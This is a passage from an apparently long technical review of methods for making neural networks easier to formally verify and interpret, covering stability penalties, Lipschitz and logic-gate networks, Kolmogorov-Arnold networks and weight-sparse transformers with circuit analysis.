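| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 31.28% → 26.78% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns. In the bottom row, it is between 7.09% and 31.28% for the control, and between 20.27% and 26.78% for the network with the penalty. So the penalty nearly tripled the share of images proven robust, but it lowered the upper limit on the share that could be robust. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the solver finishing in time. The network itself may well have become less robust, and its accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

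The researchers suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. This seems plausible, since unstable neurons let a network respond differently to similar inputs. They think accuracy stayed high on digits because the networks had more capacity than the task required.

Making the network larger also made proofs harder. For digits with a perturbation of 0.3, the researchers trained a larger network with the same penalty. It withstood slightly more attacks than the smaller one (93.25%), but the solver proved robustness for only 59.60% of the images it tried.

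### Changing the activation function

*Verification-friendly Networks* (2022) proposes using parametric ReLUs to make each unstable neuron easier for a solver to handle, rather than discouraging unstable neurons. When its input z is negative, a parametric ReLU outputs a·z instead of 0, where a is a slope that training can adjust.

A parametric ReLU tightens the linear relaxation. The relaxation bounds an unstable ReLU from above with a straight line, and the gap between the line and the function is largest at z = 0, where it equals −u·l/(u − l). A parametric ReLU has a slope a between 0 and 1 on negative inputs, which multiplies this gap by 1 − a. For h1, an ordinary ReLU has a gap of 0.5, and the relaxation gave y ≥ 0.5. Setting a = 0.5 would raise the bound to 0.75, and a = 0.75 would raise it to 0.875, which is enough to prove the required 0.8 without branching. At a = 1 there would be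 no gap, but the neuron would be linear and could contribute nothing beyond a weighted sum of the inputs.

These networks took about a tenth of the computation to verify with a solver based on bound propagation, with 30% to 100% fewer timeouts and no loss of accuracy. Adversarially trained networks with parametric ReLUs had up to 36% higher certified robustness than those with ordinary ReLUs.

### Simplifying a network after training

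Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, start from a network that someone has already trained. Their method goes through the network one layer at a time and looks for new weights and biases with the smallest possible sum of absolute values. The new layer must meet three conditions on a set of validation images:

- Every neuron stays on or off for the same images as before.
- No neuron's output changes by more than a chosen tolerance.
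- The network still predicts the same class for each image.

The first condition fixes each image's activation pattern, so linear programming can find the new weights. For digit classifiers with two to eight hidden layers, finding them took 40 seconds to about ten minutes.

Baninajjar and colleagues report large gains, with one verifier proving robustness for up to 76 times as many images. That ratio comes from a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the count rose from just 1 of 200 test images to 76 at a perturbation of 0.03. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and the same perturbation, the share rose from 3.5% to 70%.

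These results came from incomplete verifiers, so some of the images without a proof may have been robust. To find out, the researchers ran a complete verifier on their smallest network, which had two hidden layers of 50 neurons. They checked each of the 200 images against each of the nine wrong labels, allowing ten minutes for each of the 1,800 cases.

| Result | Original network | Simplified network |
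|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 41 | 1,237 |
| Counterexample found | 805 | 275 |
| Timed out | 954 | 288 |

In 269 cases, the verifier found a counterexample for the original network and proved the simplified one robust. The simplified network was therefore more robust as well as easier to verify. For larger networks, more than three quarters of the cases timed out.

Deleting only the smallest weights helped much less. Baninajjar and colleagues tested networks from which other researchers had removed the smallest 10% to 90% of the weights. These networks were still accurate but no easier to verify than the original. This is probably because the smallest weights add very little to |W|r in the interval formula, so removing them hardly tightens the bounds. Deleting tiny weights did help Xiao and colleagues, but their solver benefits from having fewer variables, while the verifiers in this test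 depend mostly on tight bounds. The number of zeros in a network therefore doesn't reliably show how easy it is to verify.

The simplification had mixed effects on accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% on networks that detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings, but rose from 91.5% to 92.0% on networks that detect irregular heartbeats. A large digit classifier's accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers allowed each neuron's output to change by up to 30%. The researchers attribute this drop to the small validation set, which gave the method few examples of what it had to preserve.

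### Making neurons behave consistently

The stability penalty depends on bounds for one perturbation size, and a network trained for one size may be hard to verify at another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid computing bounds. For each training image, their method searches for a nearby image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, and trains the network to respond more similarly to the two images.

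Ideally, the method would count the neurons that are on for both images or off for both. That count changes in jumps, so the method instead uses the cosine similarity between the two images' lists of sums in each layer, which is highest when the lists point in the same direction. It gives more weight to layers with few neurons, because a strict constraint on the largest layers could stop the network from learning complex features. Another term keeps the predicted probabilities for the two images close together.

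Liu and colleagues trained digit classifiers to withstand perturbations of 0.3 and tested them at several perturbation sizes with α,β-CROWN, the solver that won the 2026 competition. For their largest digit network, which had 1.9 million weights, the solver proved robustness to perturbations of 0.2 on 46.3% of the images, compared with 2.3% for the best of three other training methods. On average, 68.7% of the neurons were stable, compared with 17.2%. Test accuracy was 99.0%, almost the same as for the other methods.

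The stability penalty performed surprisingly badly in this comparison. Only 4.3% of the neurons were stable in the large network trained with it, fewer than with either form of adversarial training. The shape of the penalty may be part of the reason. For a neuron whose bounds are −3 and 3, the penalty is so close to its maximum of 1 that small changes to the bounds barely affect it, so it gives training almost no signal. In a large network with large perturbations, interval bounds can easily be at least that wide. The results also depend on how Liu and colleagues set up the older method, which was originally used with L1 regularisation and pruning.

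At a perturbation of 0.2, combining the two methods raised the share proved from 1.5%, with the stability penalty alone, to 88.5%, and test accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. On a network with 160,000 weights, however, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

A high share of stable neurons does not guarantee that a solver can prove robustness. At a perturbation of 0.3, the network with 0.16 million weights had 47.8% stable neurons, and the solver proved robustness for 60.1% of the images. The network with 1.9 million weights had a higher share, 52.5%, but because it was larger, that still left many unstable neurons. The solver proved none of the images robust within two minutes, although 91.9% survived an attack.

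### How large a network can be

These co-designed networks are small, and the largest that Liu and colleagues trained had 2.4 million weights. Solvers can sometimes handle much larger networks. The largest in the 2026 verification competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, according to Ladner and colleagues. It was also the largest in the 2025 competition. It accounts for just 18 problems. The easiest allow only one pixel to change, and the hardest allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

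The number of weights can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the size of the input set matters too. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of image-generating networks with up to 68 million weights. Three tools solved all 21 of its problems. These networks have only five inputs, so a solver can cut the input set into small boxes instead of branching on neurons.

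The winning tool settled only 129 of 200 problems within the 100-second limit when tested on two classifiers for small colour photographs. Each classifier had 3,072 inputs and fewer than 4 million weights. The team that proposed this benchmark had removed the images that basic bound propagation could already prove robust, which left harder ones than average. But the team had also used bound propagation to train the classifiers, which should have made them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

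Solvers have made the most progress on small networks with few inputs. At first, some of the original collision avoidance problems took days to solve, and solvers never finished others. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem. These networks have only five inputs, while current language models have billions of weights and take long texts as input. Co-design would have to work at a much larger scale to help with language models.

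### What a reader gains

Xiao et al., Baninajjar et al. and Liu et al. judged their networks by accuracy, resistance to attack, proofs and solver time. They didn't measure how easy the networks are to interpret, so any gain in interpretability is an inference from the designs.

The clearest benefit is that an explanation of one prediction should hold over a wider area. An OpenBox formula is valid only inside one linear region, but if every neuron is stable within the permitted perturbation, the same formula holds for every image in that range. In the two-neuron network with the bias of −2, a single formula covers the whole square. Real networks still have unstable neurons, and each one can change the formula. In the largest CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues trained, at most 80.1% of neurons were stable.

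A reader would learn little about the network as a whole from even a fully stable neighbourhood. Its images differ only by slight changes to their pixels, and a person would usually see them as the same picture. Understanding how a classifier distinguishes a 3 from an 8 requires knowing what changes between images of the two digits, which are much further apart.

A stable neuron can also be polysemantic. A neuron is stable if slight changes to an image don't switch it on or off, and polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. For example, a neuron could be firmly on for every picture of a cat or a car and firmly off for every other picture. This neuron would be polysemantic, but a solver would never need to branch on it when checking slight changes to any of these pictures.

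Sparser weights could help a reader more directly, by leaving fewer connections to trace. Chu and colleagues found that constraints favouring sparse connections made the coefficients of a tiny clothing classifier easier to recognise. However, simpler weights need not change what a neuron represents. When Baninajjar and colleagues set the tolerance in *VNN* to zero, every neuron must have exactly the same output as before on every validation image, so a neuron that responded to several unrelated features of those images would still respond to all of them.

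Other changes that help a solver could make a network harder to interpret. A parametric ReLU with a positive slope on negative inputs almost never outputs zero, so it affects the next layer on almost every input. If h1 were such a neuron, "both inputs are high" would no longer describe it accurately, because it would also affect the next layer when both were low.

Removing neurons that are rarely on could do more damage to interpretability. A neuron that responds to fewer than 10% of images may detect something specific, and an interpreter would probably prefer it to one that is on half the time. Xiao and colleagues replaced such neurons with zero because the network classified images about equally well without them. That is a sensible reason to remove a neuron, but it doesn't show whether the neuron had a clear meaning.

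## Architectures that are easier to check by construction

Stability penalties and pruning adjust the weights of an ordinary ReLU network, but a designer can also change the network's components. Lipschitz-constrained networks have a fixed limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes, so proving robustness takes very little computation. Logic gate networks replace neurons with Boolean operations, so a Boolean satisfiability solver can check them without approximation. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a separate curve for each connection. Researchers proposed them partly because people can inspect the curves, but most existing solvers cannot handle these networks directly.

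### A limit on how fast the output can change

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Here, "change" usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A bound on this distance limits the total change to an image, whereas the ε in earlier sections limits the change to each pixel separately.

Suppose a classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If the list of scores is L-Lipschitz, moving the input by a distance d changes the list by at most L·d. The gap between the top two scores closes fastest if the top score falls by L·d/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount. The gap then shrinks by √2·L·d, so the prediction cannot change as long as

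d < (top score − second score) / (√2·L).

The margin is the difference between the two highest scores, and the distance calculated from it is a certificate. If L is 1 and the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "ship", the margin is 0.7, and no change to the input smaller than 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49 can alter the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes only one run of the network, because the network already computes the scores.

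It is hard to find a small L that is also correct. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid L. ReLU has a constant of 1, and a weight matrix has a constant equal to its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. In the two-neuron network, both sets of weights have a constant of √2, so L = 2. At the centre of the unit square y is 2, and no point in the square is more than 0.707 from the centre, so y is at least 2 − 2 × 0.707 ≈ 0.59. This bound is tighter than the 0.5 from linear relaxation, but still too low to prove a bound of 0.8.

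In an ordinary deep network, the product is usually far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem by keeping the length of every vector the same. Most Lipschitz networks therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights and have L = 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train them:

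- Add a penalty that pulls the weights towards orthogonality. This gets close but doesn't strictly guarantee the constant.
- Compute the weights from freely adjustable numbers with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix, for example by dividing a matrix by its largest singular value.
- Change the training step so that it always moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Training must also produce large margins, or the certified distances will be correct but close to zero. A large margin guarantees little without a small Lipschitz constant L. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a photograph, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network's prediction for the same photograph was guaranteed up to a distance of about 0.24.

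### What the certificate covers and costs

The largest networks of this kind now have billions of weights. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with up to two billion weights on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows its results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for networks trained without extra images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated distance.

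| Images | Weights | Distance | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These certificates cover whole test sets, whereas the verification competition included only a few problems on its largest network. But the distances are small. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 brightness levels, or every value to change by less than a tenth of a level.

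The loss of accuracy is large. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) reports 75% accuracy on ImageNet for an ordinary ResNet-50, which has roughly 25 million weights. Part of the loss comes from requiring wide margins. When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-weight network for the larger distance, its accuracy fell from 57% to 41%. More data and larger models help. With computer-generated training images and 512 million weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 92.7% and certified accuracy at 36/255 to 81.7%.

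The certificate also proves much less than a solver can. It guarantees that a prediction is stable, even if the prediction is wrong. When a certificate is too small, the user gets no counterexample and doesn't learn whether one exists.

Attention has no Lipschitz constant because it multiplies activations together, so its slope can grow without limit. Researchers have built substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional image classifiers.

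Certificates can fail because of errors in the code that computes them. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published program that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified a digit classifier as robust on 98.42% of test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. They also warn that the usual method of estimating the largest singular value approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and every certified distance is too large.

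### Clearer saliency maps

Serrurier and colleagues tested whether Lipschitz networks are also easier to explain. They used saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In ordinary networks these maps are often noisy, with many of the highlighted pixels outside the object.

Their networks combined the Lipschitz constraint with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. This loss pushes the scores of the two classes as far apart as the constraint allows. The researchers proved that if the classes are well separated and training finds the best solution, the gradient at each input points directly at the nearest point on the decision boundary. The saliency map then shows what would have to change for the network to predict the other class. Changing an image of a handwritten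 0 along the gradient turned it into a recognisable 5, but the results were less clear on ImageNet.

One test of a saliency map replaces groups of pixels and measures how well the map predicts the drop in the score. When the replacement was random noise, the correlation on ImageNet was 0.240 for the Lipschitz network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. On pictures of cats and dogs, the correlations were much closer, at 0.091 and 0.080. The Lipschitz network's maps also changed less between similar images. On photographs in which people had indicated the important parts, the Lipschitz networks' maps matched people's choices better than those of more than 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match them.

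Accuracy on ImageNet was 67%, or 70% with twice as many weights, and training took three to six times as long as for an ordinary network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also reports more consistent explanations for Lipschitz networks than for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. However, the networks Serrurier and colleagues compared also differed in their loss and activation functions, so the improvement may not come from the constraint alone.

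A clear saliency map, like the coefficients that OpenBox extracts, describes the slope of the output at one input. It isn't a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't show which neurons or circuits produce that slope.

Some Lipschitz designs could make individual neurons harder to read. ReLU discards information when it sets negative values to zero, so these networks often use other activation functions. LipNeXt, for example, can apply the absolute value to some channels. A neuron in one of these channels gives the same output for a pattern and its exact negative, so a reader cannot tell from the output which was present.

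### Networks of logic gates

In a logic gate network, every unit takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of them, such as AND or XOR. The wiring is random and stays fixed. During training, each unit computes a blend of all 16 functions with adjustable weights. Afterwards, each unit keeps a single function.

The inputs must also be 0s and 1s. An age, for instance, becomes a series of yes/no answers to questions such as "over 30?" and "over 40?". Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network predicts the class with the most gates that output 1.

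Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, translate such a network into a logic puzzle of the same kind as 3-SAT and give it to a standard SAT solver. Each gate becomes a few clauses. If c is the output of an AND gate with inputs a and b, the clauses are:

- a or not c
- b or not c
- c or not a or not b

All three hold exactly when c equals "a and b". The translation involves no approximation, so there are no loose bounds to tighten. The worst case is still hard, because SAT is NP-complete.

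The researchers checked fairness across the whole input space, a much broader property than robustness around one test image. Their formula contains two copies of the network, and the solver searches for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, but receive different predictions. One prediction must have confidence above a chosen threshold, where confidence is the winning class's share of the output gates that are on. If no such pair exists, no prediction above the threshold depends on the attribute. A search over thresholds finds approximately the lowest one for which this holds.

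They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets about people, covering topics such as credit and income. The solver completed the whole search within eight hours on every dataset except German Credit, where nearly all networks with more than 100 gates per layer timed out. Individual queries could be much faster, taking under ten seconds each for one of the largest networks trained on COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset. The size of the output layer affected the time much more than the size of the earlier layers did, probably because more output gates allow more confidence levels.

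Accuracy mostly matched or exceeded that of the ordinary networks in an earlier study of the same properties. But Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce that study's running times, so they didn't measure how much time the gates save compared with ordinary networks. Their results also show that a proof can hold only because it applies to no inputs. When they tested robustness on an income dataset and allowed larger changes to the inputs, the solver returned confidence thresholds that no input could reach.

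### Could a person read the gates?

*Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020) says that logic "can be more interpretable", which is a common hope. A single gate is certainly more interpretable, because an AND gate computes exactly "both inputs are high", a description that was only approximate for h1. Kresse and colleagues did not test whether people could understand their networks, but the architecture gives some indication of whether they could.

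A gate in the third layer depends on at most eight input bits, because each layer can at most double the number. A reader could therefore write out any output gate as a table with at most 256 rows, or perhaps as a short rule, which is far easier to interpret than a neuron that depends on every input. However, the largest networks have 300 output gates, so the prediction is a vote among 300 rules. Because the wiring is random, a rule may also combine unrelated facts. The tables quickly become useless in deeper networks, since an output gate in a ten-layer network could depend on 1,024 bits.

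With thousands of gates, a reader would need to find groups that perform a recognisable function, just as with ordinary neurons. There may be more than one way to group them, even if every gate is exact. Hadad and colleagues built a six-part XOR network with equally simple parts, but two different circuits each reproduce its output exactly.

### A curve on every connection

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, takes its name from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from one-variable functions and addition. Each unit in a layer computes

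y_j = φ_j1(x_1) + φ_j2(x_2) + … + φ_jn(x_n),

where training determines the shape of every function φ. In the original design, each φ is a spline. The units only add, so everything else the network learns is in curves that a person can plot. *Input Convex Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) gives this as the reason why KANs are "known to be more interpretable" than ordinary networks.

A KAN's curves make it harder to verify than a ReLU network. Every ReLU neuron has the same shape, made of two straight pieces, so solver developers can prepare for it in advance. A KAN has a different smooth curve on each connection. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces each curve with straight pieces and records the largest error this causes. The result is equivalent to a ReLU network with a small uncertain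 term at each curve, which a solver can handle. More pieces reduce the error but create more cases to check, so the method gives the most pieces to the curves whose errors could affect the output most.

This worked on KANs with 20 to 22,200 parameters. With 53,200 parameters, the solver ran out of time on all but the coarsest approximations. The bounds were also often loose. For a weather network, the guaranteed output range was 0.511 wide when each input could vary by 0.01 in either direction, and 0.691 wide when each could vary by 0.1. A tenfold increase in the input range widened the output range by only about 35%, which suggests that much of the width came from the approximation.

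In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) tested the interpretability claim on a language model with about ten million parameters, more than 400 times as many as the largest KAN that Schwartz and colleagues could handle. They reconstructed all 884,736 curves in its KAN layers. A person would need more than a year of working days to look at each curve for ten seconds.

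They also checked whether a simple formula, such as a cubic or a sigmoid, fitted the 50 most active curves in each layer. At the lowest setting for how flexible the curves could be, 97% fitted very closely. At higher settings, the share dropped to 18.7% and then 13.3%. The extra flexibility did not improve the model's predictions, so the simplest curves were the better choice in this experiment. But even before training, about 63% of the most active curves at the lowest setting fitted a simple formula. Much of the simplicity therefore came from the limit on flexibility and is weak evidence of what the model had learned.

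The spline KAN also performed worse than an ordinary network, scoring about 59% compared with about 63% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50%. In a separate comparison, it took about twice as long to train and to generate text. Some KAN variants matched the ordinary network on the grammar test, but they use ordinary weight matrices and share learned functions among groups of units. They therefore lack the separate curve on each connection that was supposed to make KANs readable.

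Researchers working with scientific data often want to turn a KAN into a formula. The standard method picks the best-fitting function for each curve separately, from a list that includes sines, logarithms and powers. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, explain why this is unreliable. Over a limited range, several functions may fit a curve about equally well, so retraining from a different random start can produce a different formula. A small error in one curve also changes the inputs to the curves after it.

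Sovrano and colleagues instead try each candidate inside the network, retrain the whole network briefly, and keep the candidate that gives the lowest overall error. On ten physics formulas, a version of this method had the lowest typical error in seven cases, and in the best case it reduced the error by 99.8%. Lower error doesn't prove that the recovered formula is the right one, though. The method also requires a lot of training. With 25 candidates and 100 training steps for each, every curve takes 2,500 steps, so converting the language model's 884,736 curves would take more than two billion.

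### Simple parts and an understandable whole

A KAN can compute the product of two numbers exactly, because

x1·x2 = (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4.

The first layer forms x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 with four straight lines, and the second layer needs only two parabolas. All six curves are very simple, but none looks like multiplication, so a reader has to put them together and recognise the algebra. A later version of KANs, which Sovrano and colleagues used, adds units that multiply, so the network can represent a product directly.

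Facts about a network's parts combine by fixed rules, so a solver doesn't need to recognise anything in the network. Lipschitz constants multiply, the clauses for separate gates join into one formula, and the errors of approximate curves add up with known weights. The solver can apply these rules thousands of times, although the bounds may become loose or the search too long. There are no such rules for combining descriptions such as "a parabola" or "an AND gate". Knowing what every part does is therefore enough to define the solver's problem, but a human reader must still work out what the parts do together, which is most of the work of interpreting the network.

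Occasionally, a property of the parts also holds for the whole network in a form people can use. Schwartz and colleagues mention a kind of KAN in which every curve can only rise. Sums and chains of rising functions also rise, so verifying the output range takes just two runs of the network, one with every input at its minimum and one with every input at its maximum. A reader also knows, without inspecting the curves, that raising an input never lowers the output. This design suits only tasks where that should be true, which rules out most of what people want from neural networks.

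## Transformers with most weights set to zero

Logic gate networks and KANs replace a network's parts with simpler ones. Weight-sparse transformers keep the ordinary parts but remove most of the connections between them, so that each part interacts with only a few others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI with small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw in full. However, the models need far more computation than ordinary ones, and researchers disagree about how well the circuits match what the models compute.

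### Training with few connections

The models are transformers that predict the next token (a word, symbol or fragment of a word) in Python code. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Each entry in the list is called a channel, and most of the models have 2,048 channels.

In a dense model, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. The model can therefore spread one concept over many channels and reuse those channels for other concepts, which is called superposition. This is harder when each neuron has only a handful of connections. Gao and colleagues hoped that limiting connections would lead the model to represent each concept with its own neuron or channel.

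Training starts with a dense model. After every step, the method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights it keeps shrinks steadily, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can return if its update is large enough. The activations are also mildly sparse, with about 1 in 4 nonzero.

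The one dense component is a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with `.add` or `+=` accordingly.

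For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well. A circuit consists of nodes connected by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

The search gives each node an adjustable number and keeps the node if that number is positive. It ablates every other node by fixing its activation at its average over the training data. Gradient-based training adjusts the numbers to reduce the task error plus a penalty for each node kept. The switch between keeping and dropping a node is a sudden jump with no slope to follow, the same problem Xiao and colleagues had with the signs of bounds. The search therefore runs the model with each node either kept or ablated, but computes the update using the slope of a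 smooth curve in place of the jump.

The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. At any given target, circuits in a sparse model had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits contain parts that the model needs.

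Counting edges favours sparse models, though. A dense model has nearly all possible connections between its nodes, so its circuits have many more edges than sparse circuits with the same number of nodes. Some of the 16-fold difference may therefore come from the sparse model having fewer weights, rather than from it doing the task in a simpler way.

### How a model closes a string

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

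It relies on an attention head, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the keys of this token and the earlier ones to get scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The circuit works as follows:

- An early layer has a neuron that is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
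- A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value.
- The last token has a positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The model then predicts the matching closing mark.

Suppose the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and the query is 5. The attention weights are proportional to e^(query × key), which is about 148 for the opening mark and 1 for every other token. With 20 other tokens, the opening mark gets 148/168, or 88%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88, and the sign shows whether the opening mark was double or single.

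The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit, so there isn't much else they could be doing. Gao and colleagues also checked one of the circuit's nodes on ordinary training data. Its value was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this node as a good example, and not every node showed such a clear pattern.

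### How a model counts brackets

In another task, the model must close a Python list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is nested inside another one. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. A channel in one attention head detects open brackets. The head attends about equally to all the tokens so far, so it outputs the detector's average value over them. A second head compares this average to a threshold, and the model predicts `]]` if the average is higher.

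Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the text. For example, if the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, then in a text of 10 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average is only 0.05, and we would expect the model to wrongly close it with a single bracket. The quotation mark circuit is less vulnerable to this problem because a longer text shrinks the head's output without changing its sign.

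Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, without ablation, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed on these lists. Gao and colleagues also predicted that an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and it did.

These tests are stronger evidence than the size of the circuit. The researchers used their interpretation to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those they had used to find it, and the intact model made those mistakes.

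The circuit is less isolated than the first, however, with 283 connections between its channels and the rest of the model. The researchers also removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that doing this carelessly can hide superposition. They could only partly interpret the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

### What sparsity costs

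Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. At the sizes that Gao and colleagues tried, enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the same number of connections can go in more places and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more text also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

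The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An H100, a widely used chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion by other means. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, so the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses its slower circuits. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

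The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge a year later. Even if larger models could be trained, circuits for complicated behaviour might have too many nodes for a person to follow. The researchers suggest that automated tools could help, but acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

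### Bridges to dense models

Nobody is likely to build a leading model this way, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention and neuron layer. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrid models, in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest, for matching the dense model's predictions.

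If the translation works, researchers can find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the dense model. In one test, they gave both models a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark. The bridge carried this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, which concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon.

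These are two hand-picked channels in one small, four-layer dense model. They show that the sparse model's channel corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit.

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense models learn similar circuits even without bridges. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how hard this is to test. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared a dense version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

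When Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in each model, the lists overlapped a lot. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, sometimes close to chance. Low overlap doesn't prove that the models work differently, because two models can carry out the same method in different places. But high overlap is not good evidence of a shared method if it depends on how the researcher breaks ties.

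### Doubts about the circuits

An independent replication tested sparse models trained on simple English stories. It measured circuits by their number of nodes, which avoids the built-in advantage sparse models have when edges are counted. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

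The replication's author then found several signs that the circuits were unfaithful, the most striking of which came from a nonsense task. In the original task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he", depending on the name. The nonsense version required "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The original task took only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but pruning had still produced a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

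Ablation changes the model as well as revealing what is in it. For example, if four nodes add 3, −3, 2 and −2 to a word's score, their combined effect is zero. Deleting the −3 node raises the score by 3, and deleting the 3 node lowers it by 3. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find a combination of deletions that gives almost any desired result.

Some nodes also had a different role in the circuit than in the complete model. In one circuit, a node was negative on female names and close to zero elsewhere, but in the complete model it was positive on male names. In another circuit, an attention head gave every token equal weight, whereas in the complete model it concentrated on the name.

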